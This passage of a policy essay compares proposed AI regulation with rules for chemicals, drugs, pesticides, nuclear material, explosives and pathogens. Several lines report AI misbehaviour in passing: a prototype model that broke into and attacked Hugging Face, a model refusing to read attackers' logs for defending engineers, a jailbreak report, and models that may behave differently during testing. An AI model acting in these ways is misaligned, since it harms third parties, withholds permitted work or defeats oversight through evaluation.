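The closest equivalent for an AI agent would describe what the agent can access. A provider might test an agent with access to one mailbox, no internet connection and a person approving each payment, and tell customers that its results hold under those conditions. An accounting firm that wanted the agent to log in to its suppliers' websites would have the same choices as the printer. It could restrict the agent, ask the provider to test the wider access, buy a different product, or run its own tests and report them. Williams and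 colleagues similarly suggest that developers should set "safe operating parameters" for those who modify their models, an idea they borrow from the directions for use on food additives.

This could prevent many accidents among honest customers. But the chemical version works partly because the printer can measure the vapour in its workshop and compare it with a limit. Nobody can yet say how much access to a computer network is safe for a given agent, so the customer's own assessment would be mostly judgement.

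Exposure scenarios are also written for people who want to use the product safely. They don't stop someone who intends harm, and the EU has a separate law on selling the public chemicals that can be used to make bombs. REACH places the customer's duties only on people who use a substance in their work, so the maker has to consider household uses itself. That is manageable for paint thinner sold with a label and a childproof cap. A public chatbot is also a consumer product, but its provider would have to write scenarios for anything a user might type.

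## Medicines and pesticides: approval for a stated use

Under REACH, a company can sell most substances once it has submitted its data, but medicines and pesticides need a regulator's approval before they can be sold. The regulator approves each product for particular uses, along with the wording of the label that describes them. In the United States, a doctor may prescribe a medicine for a disease its label doesn't mention, while a farmer who departs from a pesticide's label usually breaks federal law. Anyone who wants similar approval for AI models has to decide what a model's stated use would be, and what should happen when people use it for something else.

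### The disasters behind the drug laws

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. No law required safety tests, and the company had checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because its name, "elixir", falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

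Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The act required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before marketing it, but they could start sales if the FDA did not object within the review period, normally 60 days.

The second disaster was caused by thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in dozens of countries took for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies, most of them outside the United States, were born with malformed limbs and other injuries. Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the American applicant for better safety data. The company had nevertheless given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors as an "experiment". In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on human trials and required new drugs to have the FDA's explicit approval and "substantial evidence" from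 well-controlled studies that they work.

The effectiveness requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, which was dangerous rather than ineffective. But it led the FDA to review about 3,400 products that it had cleared for safety between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of them ineffective.

### From first trial to restricted sale

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA its plan for human trials and waits 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trials. Phase 1 trials look for safe doses, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug, and researchers look for signs that it helps. Phase 3 trials may involve thousands of patients. Researchers typically assign some patients at random to the new drug and the rest to a placebo or an existing treatment, so that any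 difference in the results is probably due to the drug. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

The FDA approves a drug for an indication, meaning a particular disease in a particular group of patients. It needs to specify the use because whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks depends on who is taking it and for what. Severe nausea may be an acceptable side effect of a cancer drug but not of a hay fever pill.

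Even large trials miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one death. The painkiller Vioxx reached the market in 1999, and more than 20 million Americans had taken it by 2004. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it that year because a new trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order further studies and label changes after approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) studied 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 32% of them, the FDA or the maker later withdrew the product, added the FDA's most serious type of warning or issued a new safety alert.

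The FDA can also restrict who gets a drug. When it finally approved thalidomide in 1998, for a painful complication of leprosy, it required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and pharmacies could dispense only four weeks' supply at a time.

### Prescribing beyond the label

Very few Americans have leprosy, and most American patients who took thalidomide had cancer. In 1999 researchers reported that about a third of 84 patients with advanced multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, had improved on the drug. Doctors then prescribed it widely for myeloma, although the FDA did not approve that use until 2006. Prescribing it for myeloma before then was legal because the FDA regulates the sale of drugs and leaves the practice of medicine to doctors and the states that license them.

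David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford (2006) estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off label, and that 73% of this use had little or no scientific support. Tewodros Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and found that adverse reactions were 44% more frequent for off-label uses than for approved ones. But when strong evidence supported an off-label use, reactions were about as frequent as for approved uses, so the risk seems to depend more on the strength of the evidence than on approval.

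The company has much less freedom than the doctor and generally can't promote a drug for an unapproved use. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included such promotion. A federal appeals court has since limited prosecutions over truthful statements, on free speech grounds. The American system thus controls what the maker claims and relies on doctors, who can lose their licences or be sued for malpractice, to judge unapproved uses.

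### Pesticide labels as law

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) began in 1947 as little more than a register. The Secretary of Agriculture could not refuse to register a pesticide, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) recounts. Congress rewrote the law in 1972 and put the new EPA in charge.

A company now has to submit the pesticide's formula, test results and a proposed label. The EPA can register the product only if it concludes that it won't generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects" on people or the environment. Under FIFRA, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide, so a rather toxic product can be registered if it is valuable enough to farmers. The EPA doesn't usually check whether farm pesticides work, presumably because farmers can see whether the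 weeds have died, while patients who recover often can't tell whether a medicine was responsible.

Makers must report new evidence of harm after registration, and the EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years. The agency can cancel a registration, and in an emergency it can suspend one immediately.

A pesticide label may specify the crops, the maximum dose, the weather and the protective clothing. Under FIFRA, using a pesticide in a way inconsistent with its label is an offence, even if nobody is harmed. A few exceptions generally let a farmer use a smaller dose than the label gives, or treat an unlisted pest on a listed crop, unless the label forbids it. States do most of the enforcement, which is often mild. A farmer's first civil violation normally brings only a warning.

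The EPA also limits who may use more dangerous pesticides. Only certified applicators, or people they supervise, may apply these "restricted-use" products. States run the certification, and farmers can qualify to treat their own land.

### Dicamba in the field

Dicamba kills broad-leaved weeds, but it also injures most soybeans, fruit trees and vegetables, and it can evaporate and drift onto them. Monsanto developed cotton and soybeans that tolerate it, and sold the seeds in 2015 and 2016, before the EPA had approved any dicamba product for spraying over the growing plants. Some farmers illegally sprayed older dicamba products anyway, damaging their neighbours' crops.

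The EPA approved less volatile versions of dicamba in late 2016, with limits on spraying conditions such as wind speed. About 2,700 official complaints followed the next summer, and Kevin Bradley, a weed scientist at the University of Missouri, estimated that dicamba had damaged 3.6 million acres of soybeans, or about 4% of the national crop. The EPA then made the products restricted-use and required special training, but complaints continued. In 2020 a federal appeals court cancelled the approvals, finding that the EPA had understated the damage and that the label's instructions were difficult, if not impossible, to follow.

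Within months the EPA approved dicamba again, with cut-off dates and wider buffer zones. It received about 3,500 reports of damage in 2021 and concluded that the new rules had made little difference. Another court cancelled these approvals in 2024 because of a procedural error. In February 2026 the EPA approved dicamba for two more growing seasons.

Label rules failed here for several reasons. The chemical could evaporate days after a farmer had sprayed it correctly. The instructions left farmers few suitable hours for spraying. Damage showed up a week or more later, when an inspector could seldom tell which field the vapour had come from. The seeds also gave farmers a strong reason to spray, and some planted them partly to protect themselves from their neighbours' spraying. This record shows that neither certification nor stricter instructions can make up for a product that causes harm when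 people use it properly. Dicamba is an unusually difficult pesticide, however, so the record doesn't prove that farmers ignore labels in general.

Farmers got some money through the courts instead. In 2020 Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, agreed to pay up to $400 million to settle their claims over drift.

### Thalidomide and dicamba compared

| | Thalidomide in 1999 | Dicamba in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
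| Approved use | A complication of leprosy | Listed uses, such as weeds in corn |
| Use beyond the label | Multiple myeloma | Spraying over tolerant cotton and soybeans |
| Legal? | Yes, if everyone followed the distribution rules | No |
| Who chose the use | A licensed doctor, with the patient's consent | The farmer |
| Who bore most of the risk | The patient | The neighbours |
| What followed | Approval for myeloma in 2006 | Approval of other versions later in 2016 |

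The two rows before the last probably explain much of the difference in law. The myeloma patient had a serious illness, agreed to the risk and had a professional's advice, while the farmer whose orchard was damaged had not agreed to any risk. When an unapproved use of thalidomide threatened an unborn child, who could not consent, the law did not rely on the doctor's judgement. The requirements for pregnancy tests and registration applied to every patient, whatever the disease.

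AI models have uses of both kinds. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash mainly risks their own health, though no doctor supervises the exchange. Someone who gives an AI agent free access to the internet may endanger strangers, so the pesticide rule seems the better model for that use.

### Suing over an approved label

Depending on the statute, an injured person may still be able to sue a product's maker for giving too little warning after a regulator has approved the label. FIFRA forbids states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and courts treat a duty that arises from a state lawsuit as such a requirement.

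In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), 29 Texas peanut farmers said Dow's weedkiller Strongarm had stunted their plants in alkaline soil. Its label recommended it wherever peanuts grow, and the EPA had never reviewed whether it worked. The Supreme Court held that FIFRA did not block claims about defective design, careless testing or broken warranties, because those don't require a different label. It also let claims about labelling continue if state law required no more than FIFRA did.

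The EPA does review safety warnings. John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as a probable carcinogen, but the EPA had repeatedly concluded that it was not likely to cause cancer.

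On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that federal law required Monsanto to use the approved label, and that the company would have risked penalties for adding a warning on its own. Durnell's claim would have required a different label, so FIFRA blocked it. Durnell had argued that Missouri law and FIFRA required the same thing, an adequate warning. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, made a similar argument in dissent. Kavanaugh thought this argument did not account for the EPA's specific decision about this label. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the ruling settled a disagreement among lower courts.

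The result is fair to a company that had to use the existing label, but hard on anyone injured while a regulator is wrong or slow to act. Kavanaugh answered that makers must report new evidence to the EPA, which can then demand a new label. A new label does not help someone who is already ill.

The Court relied on its 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which gave similar protection to makers of medical devices that the FDA had approved before sale. Makers of brand-name prescription drugs usually don't have this protection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court upheld an award to a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. Congress had not written a similar clause for prescription drugs, and the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for FDA approval.

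Approval of AI models therefore need not bring immunity from lawsuits, but it could if Congress copied FIFRA's clause. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in November that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." A legislature that agrees with him should say so in the statute and leave developers free to add warnings. The Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) combines a duty of care with an override of state AI laws. The draft's effect on injured people would depend heavily on how broadly courts read the override.

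### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Three groups of researchers had studied the comparison with medicines before it became a political slogan. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on the FDA's oversight of the life sciences for rules on foundation (general-purpose) models. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) stressed the burden of proof. A regulator that can act only after harm has to find the problem itself, with few staff and often too late, whereas premarket review requires the maker to prove its case before sale. The report also objected that AI policy had concentrated on risk and neglected whether the systems work.

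Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, was more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell defined approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They thought a simple version would fit the most advanced models badly because the product is hard to define, nobody knows the range of possible harms, those harms can spread, and many parties shape a model during its life. They suggested that governments first learn from milder rules and better tests. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which supports approval regulation, lists several steps to take before applying it to the most advanced models.

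In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said that new AI models should go through a process so that companies release them once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). President Trump signed a milder executive order on June 2. It lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, Fortune (2026) reported. David Sacks, another adviser, denied that the order created an "FDA for AI" and pointed out that it ruled out a new licensing scheme, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). In July the administration considered an independent body to vet models with help from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top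 AI Models* (2026). The headline refers to FINRA, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called in October for FDA-style approval for AI (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on December 4, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and ban the most dangerous ones.

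Amodei's proposals are the most detailed from the head of a leading developer. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

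Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), went further and set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the whole industry. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that states could generally set stricter rules than the federal ones. Amodei has a stake in these rules because they would bind Anthropic, which he runs, and because large developers can absorb the cost of testing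 more easily than small ones. But the power to stop a company's internal training would be a considerable burden on Anthropic too.

Blocking a developer's internal use of an AI model resembles drug regulation, because the FDA's control begins before a drug is first tested in people, long before it is sold. An AI law with a similar rule might have covered the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

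### No indication to test against

Regulators approve a drug for a stated use, and a general-purpose model has none. It is unclear whether a model that drafts contracts well but is poor at arithmetic should pass. AI Now demands proof of effectiveness, but a regulator would first have to decide what the model should be effective at. Effectiveness is much easier to judge for a product with one use. *Certified Safe* points out that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI.

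Amodei's proposal avoids much of this problem by naming the dangers instead of the uses, as SB 1047 did. A tester would only have to check whether the model gives substantial help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack, and whether the safeguards work. Such testing is more like the toxicity tests in an early drug trial than like approval for a stated use.

But an AI regulator that looked only at four dangers would have no benefits to weigh against them. The FDA can accept a drug that kills a few patients because it saves many more. The AI regulator would have little reason to accept any of the dangers, and might block a model whose hacking skills help defenders more than attackers. FIFRA offers a partial solution, because the EPA weighs a pesticide's benefits across all its registered uses. An AI regulator could likewise consider what security teams would lose if it blocked a model.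 These benefits would be even harder to estimate than a weedkiller's, but leaving them out would mean valuing them at zero.

Someone also has to define "unacceptable". In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) writes that under the June order, which had no public standard, the White House used export controls against two Anthropic models after a report of a jailbreak. Anthropic had to withdraw both until it had negotiated their return. Londoño argues that nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

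Londoño opposes FDA-style approval, expecting it to favour established companies and punish those that politicians dislike. But Londoño thinks a process set up by Congress, with published reasons and a right of appeal, would be better than the improvised one. Amodei, who supports approval, also asks for a well-defined procedure to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The events of June suggest that they are right about this. Officials who are worried enough about a release will look for a legal power to stop it, so having no approval process does not guarantee that companies can release what they like.

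### No accepted trial

The FDA and drug companies agree on what a good trial looks like. AI testers have no standard as settled, but they can use randomized trials to study some dangers. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. About 5% of the group with AI and 7% of the group without it completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

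The experiment shows that a randomised trial of a dangerous ability is possible, but such trials can't simply take over the role they have in medicine. A drug stays the same while researchers study it, whereas developers had released stronger AI models by the time Active Site published the results in early 2026, so the finding described older models.

A trial also measures the effect on a typical participant, which is what a doctor needs to know. But the danger from a model may come from one unusually skilled and persistent user among millions, and recruiting more novices would not reveal it. Loss of control is even harder to test for, because there is no patient to observe and a model may behave differently during testing. For those dangers, a regulator would have to rely on experts' attempts to break the safeguards and on inspection of the developer's precautions, and base approval on judgement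 rather than measurement.

The limits of trials make monitoring after release more important. The FDA learned about many serious side effects only after approval, from patients who took the drugs. A provider of hosted models can restrict one within hours, much faster than a drug recall. But a regulator would have only one chance to decide on an open-weight model, and would also have to consider how others might modify it. Williams and colleagues doubt that the original developer could predict or reduce the risk from every possible modification.

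### Delay

Drugs usually take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, according to Amodei, which is much longer than an AI model takes to become obsolete. He complains about this delay in the same essay in which he proposes blocking unsafe AI models.

Patients can die when approval is slow. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law. Better evidence comes from a change in 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 years were lost to unsafe drugs.

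Deadlines may lead regulators to approve products too hastily. Carpenter, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding holds, a regulator with a month to examine each AI model might approve some on the last day because it has run out of time.

Trials take up most of a drug's seven or eight years, because researchers have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill. Computers can run many AI tests in hours, so AI approval need not take nearly as long. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), the data scientist Ben Lorica generally prefers to regulate applications under existing laws, but considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. Lorica is more worried about who would do the testing. Government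 agencies will struggle to hire enough experts, and Lorica shares Weil's worry about private testers paid by the companies they test. One possible solution is to charge fees as the FDA does, since companies pay the agency but can't switch to a more lenient one.

Amodei also proposes that developers be required to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days. Such a wait is closer to the FDA's 30-day wait before human trials than to the approval of a finished drug.

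### Usage terms as a binding label

AI providers already publish terms that forbid uses such as making weapons. A customer who breaks them may lose their account, but breaking them is not in itself a crime. Under a law modelled on FIFRA, a regulator would approve the terms, and breaking them would be an offence.

A binding label would add little against deliberate criminals, because hacking and poisoning are already crimes. It would matter more for careless users, because computer crime law depends largely on intent. A company could commit an offence just by giving an AI agent wider network access than its approved conditions allow, as a farmer does by spraying in stronger wind than the label allows. A rule like REACH's would let the company assess the wider access itself and go ahead. FIFRA's stricter approach is easier to justify when the people at risk are strangers.

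The regulator would need to check that customers can follow the terms. Otherwise a developer could write impossible ones and blame its customers for any accidents. The dicamba label had much the same defect, although the EPA had approved it. The terms would also have to be short and specific, because ordinary people use chatbots for many kinds of tasks and could not be expected to study a pesticide-style label first.

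The restricted-use category would be worth copying too. A regulator could let anyone use a model for ordinary work but confine its strongest hacking functions to certified security professionals. They would then have the access that the Hugging Face engineers lacked when an American model refused to read their attacker's logs. Certification alone didn't stop dicamba from drifting, but a provider of hosted models, unlike a pesticide inspector, has records that can show which account did what. No such records exist for an open-weight model that someone runs at home, so a binding label there would be about as hard to enforce as dicamba's was.

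## Licences to possess nuclear material, pathogens and explosives

American law regulates possession itself for plutonium, certain pathogens and most explosives, whereas regulators approve a medicine or pesticide for a stated use. Someone who keeps plutonium at home without a licence breaks the law even if they never intend to use it. If the weights of an advanced AI model are comparably dangerous, the natural counterpart would be a licence to possess them.

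### Nuclear material

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars people from holding "special nuclear material" (SNM), meaning plutonium and certain kinds of uranium, without authorisation. Until 1964 the federal government owned all of it, even when companies were using it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now licenses private holders and sorts them into three categories by the type and quantity of material they hold, as set out in its *Safeguard Categories of SNM*. For uranium, the NRC counts only the uranium-235 and sets lower limits for more highly enriched uranium.

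| Category | Plutonium or uranium-233 | Uranium enriched to 20% or more | Enriched to 10–20% | Enriched to less than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | – | – |
| II | Over 500 g | Over 1 kg | 10 kg or more | – |
| III | Over 15 g | Over 15 g | Over 1 kg | 10 kg or more |

Holders can't avoid Category I by splitting their stock between materials, because the rules add the materials together, counting each gram of plutonium as 2.5 grams of uranium-235. A company with 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1 kg of plutonium has the equivalent of 5.5 kg of uranium-235, which is over the limit, although neither material alone would be.

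Category I holders face the strictest security rules, according to the NRC's *Categories of special nuclear material*. Holders must also account for their material. Under the rules discussed in the Federal Register's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002), anyone licensed to hold more than 350 grams must report on it to the government. Accounting does not always show where material has gone. In 1965 inspectors found that a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for more than 90 kg of highly enriched uranium. Some of it had probably stuck in the pipes or gone out with the waste. Investigators also suspected that someone had diverted part of it to Israel, but nobody has proved this.

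Countries reported 147 incidents involving nuclear and other radioactive material to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only three were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and for 21 the intent was unclear. Licensing alone does not explain the low number of trafficking or malicious cases. Producing plutonium or enriched uranium takes an industrial plant, so almost anyone who wants either has to get it from an existing holder.

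### Explosives

Explosives have many more legitimate holders, including quarries, demolition firms and film crews. The *Fact Sheet* (2025) from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) lists 9,309 licensees and permittees in the industry. According to ATF's *Explosives in the United States* (2025), companies need a federal licence to import, make or distribute explosives and a permit to ship, transport or receive them. ATF inspects their storage facilities and records. Anyone who discovers a theft or loss from their stock must report it within 24 hours, according to ATF's *Explosives Theft/Loss*.

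ATF publishes a list of explosive materials every year, but the law also covers unlisted materials that meet its definition (Federal Register, 2025). A manufacturer therefore can't escape the law by inventing a new explosive. Some exceptions depend on what the material is for. Owners of antique guns, for example, can keep up to 50 pounds of black powder for sport.

The licences also don't cover ordinary goods that people can turn into explosives. The bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 consisted largely of farm fertiliser, which anyone could buy. Governments have mostly dealt with such goods through checks by sellers.

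### Pathogens, from transfer to possession

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. He used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The staff became suspicious when he rang to complain about slow delivery, and police found the vials, unopened, in the glove compartment of his car. No law prohibited him from acquiring the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

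Morse (2015), who co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, recounts their history in *Pathogen Security*. The rules took effect in 1997 and covered only laboratories that sent or received a listed pathogen. In 2001, when the FBI asked for a list of laboratories holding anthrax, the government could probably provide only an incomplete one, because a laboratory that had kept its old stock and shipped nothing did not have to register. Congress extended the rules to possession in 2002.

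A university that wants to study plague must tell the Federal Select Agent Program which pathogens it will hold, who will handle them, in which rooms and for what work. Inspectors visit before it gets a certificate of registration. The FBI checks each person's records for disqualifying facts such as a serious conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country, and repeats the check every three years. The university needs approval for each transfer and for a few kinds of experiment. It must report any theft, loss or release immediately. Knowingly holding a listed pathogen without the required registration can bring up to five years in prison.

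Possession can be a crime even when the person who has the material doesn't plan to hurt anyone. Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, faced prison and heavy fines for saving anthrax samples he should have destroyed, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*.

The Federal Select Agent Program reports that 230 organisations held registrations and 8,902 people had access at the end of 2024. During the year it made 196 inspections, approved 231 transfers and refused access to 18 people after FBI checks. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. They recovered one, and the other eight were record-keeping problems. They also reported 273 releases, a term that includes needle pricks and spills outside a safety cabinet, but none made anyone ill. Morse's article gives similar figures for earlier years. From 2004 to 2010 there were 88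 reports of losses, and investigators confirmed one, a package that a shipping company had apparently destroyed.

This is a good record, but it relies on the laboratories' own reports. Pathogens also multiply, so a thief could take a little from a culture and the inventory would still look correct.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory in Maryland, posted them alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The spores were genetically similar to those in a flask Ivins kept, but the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011)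 reports that other sources remained possible. The FBI had to rule out as many as 419 people with access to the flask or to spores from it, according to ProPublica's *Secret Reports*.

If the Justice Department is right about Ivins, a licence would not have stopped the attack, because he was the kind of person who gets access under one. The possession rules were not yet in force at the time of the 2001 attack, but they applied to him afterwards. CBS News reported that the Army did not revoke his access to the strain until November 2007, so he presumably passed the FBI's check. An expert panel later found that his decades of mental problems should have barred him from working with dangerous pathogens, according to Lawfare. The FBI's check can easily miss such a history because it looks for formal records, such as convictions and commitments to mental institutions. Laboratories with the most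 dangerous pathogens, known as Tier 1, must now also assess whether staff are suitable, before and during their access.

Registration is much better at stopping someone like Harris, who had no laboratory and had to trick a supplier. It also gives investigators a list of places to look, which the FBI lacked in 2001.

### What the rules cost research

When the government issued the possession rules, it expected them to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year, according to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*. Some scientists gave up the work, and critics said others had destroyed their collections to avoid registering. More than 400 facilities were registered at the end of 2012, and the number has since fallen by over 40%.

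The best-known attempt to measure the effect on science is a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues, which Morse summarises. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules don't cover. More papers on both listed pathogens appeared each year, but each paper cost far more. More institutions took part and new authors entered the field, although many soon left.

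| Papers per $1 million of funding | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues estimate that the cost per paper rose two to five times for listed pathogens. Since papers on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, a fairer estimate is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding surged after the letters, and some of it may have gone to animal studies and other expensive work that produces few papers. Morse makes a similar objection. The study shows that licensing did not stop research on these pathogens, but it can't be used to work out how much of the extra cost came from licensing.

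Scientists seem to accept the principle. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators thought the government should regulate these pathogens. They complain more about which pathogens are on the list. *Trimming tiers* (2025) objects that the government has never published criteria for removing a pathogen, and calls the list a "regulatory one-way street". That phrase is a little unfair, because a rule in the Federal Register (2024) took three *Brucella* species off the list in January 2025. Laboratories had registered these species with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention more often than any other pathogens on the list.

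### Is a model dangerous in itself?

Each of these regimes lists or defines materials that can do great harm if misused, and requires holders to account for their stock. The regimes work best when the material is scarce and few people have a good reason to hold it. AI model weights fit some of this description, depending on who has them.

| | Can outsiders get it without an existing holder? | Does a stock count reveal theft? | Legitimate holders |
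|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Hardly ever | Usually, within a margin of error | Few |
| Explosives | Sometimes | Usually | Thousands |
| Listed pathogens | Some occur in nature | Not reliably | 230 organisations |
| Weights in a developer's data centre | Only by training a similar model | No | A few developers and hosts |
| Published weights | Yes, by downloading them | No | Anyone |

The law treats plutonium as dangerous even when it is sitting in a vault, because its holder has already overcome the hardest obstacle to making a bomb and because very few people have a legitimate need for it. So the fact that model weights do nothing until someone runs them is not enough to rule out licensing their possession. A model that could carry out a serious cyberattack for anyone who asked would meet the first condition. Nearly every capable model fails the second, because millions of people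 use the same weights for everyday tasks such as drafting letters and debugging code, while smallpox has no comparable use.

The NRC also bases its categories on a direct measure of the dangerous material, its mass in grams. A compute threshold is a much rougher measure of danger, so tested abilities would be a better basis for deciding how well a developer must guard its model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five levels of security that such a rule could require. Each level is defined by the attackers it should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states.

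Developers often discover that a model has an ability only after training it, which seems to make it impractical to require a licence in advance. The pathogen rules deal with a similar problem. If an unregistered hospital laboratory finds anthrax in a patient's sample, it must report this and then normally destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory within seven days. The Federal Select Agent Program received 1,484 reports of such identifications in 2024. A law could likewise require a developer that finds a listed ability in a model to report it promptly, and then either secure the weights to a set standard or delete them.

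### Licensing something that can be copied

Meta tried a private version of possession licensing in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within about a week, someone posted the weights on a public forum. That single leak made them widely available, whereas each new holder of a stolen pathogen would still need a sample, a laboratory and some skill.

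To protect a model's weights, a developer has to record who opens them and how much data leaves its systems. Counting copies doesn't help much, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original where it was. The weights of a very large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a limit on outgoing data can slow a thief down and give the security team time to notice. Anthropic introduced a limit of this kind in 2025.

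Licensing would therefore suit weights in a data centre reasonably well. Customers use a hosted model without holding its weights, so only the developer and its hosting partners would need licences. Inspectors could visit them, check their records and ask how they vet staff. This would address theft, but not misuse by paying customers. OpenAI would surely have had a licence for the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, so licensing would also do little about a holder's own mistakes unless inspectors examined how the holder ran its tests.

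Once weights are published, enforcing a ban on possessing them would mean searching private computers, and most of the offenders would be students and hobbyists. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, two microbiologists whom Morse cites, warned that the pathogen rules may create a false sense of security where people with some training can find the organism in nature. That warning applies more strongly to a file that anyone can download. The pathogen list covers some synthetic genetic material, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains, but not the information needed to make it, and weights are only information. A workable rule for open-weight models would therefore require a licence to release them rather than to possess them.

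### Who wants licences, and who objects

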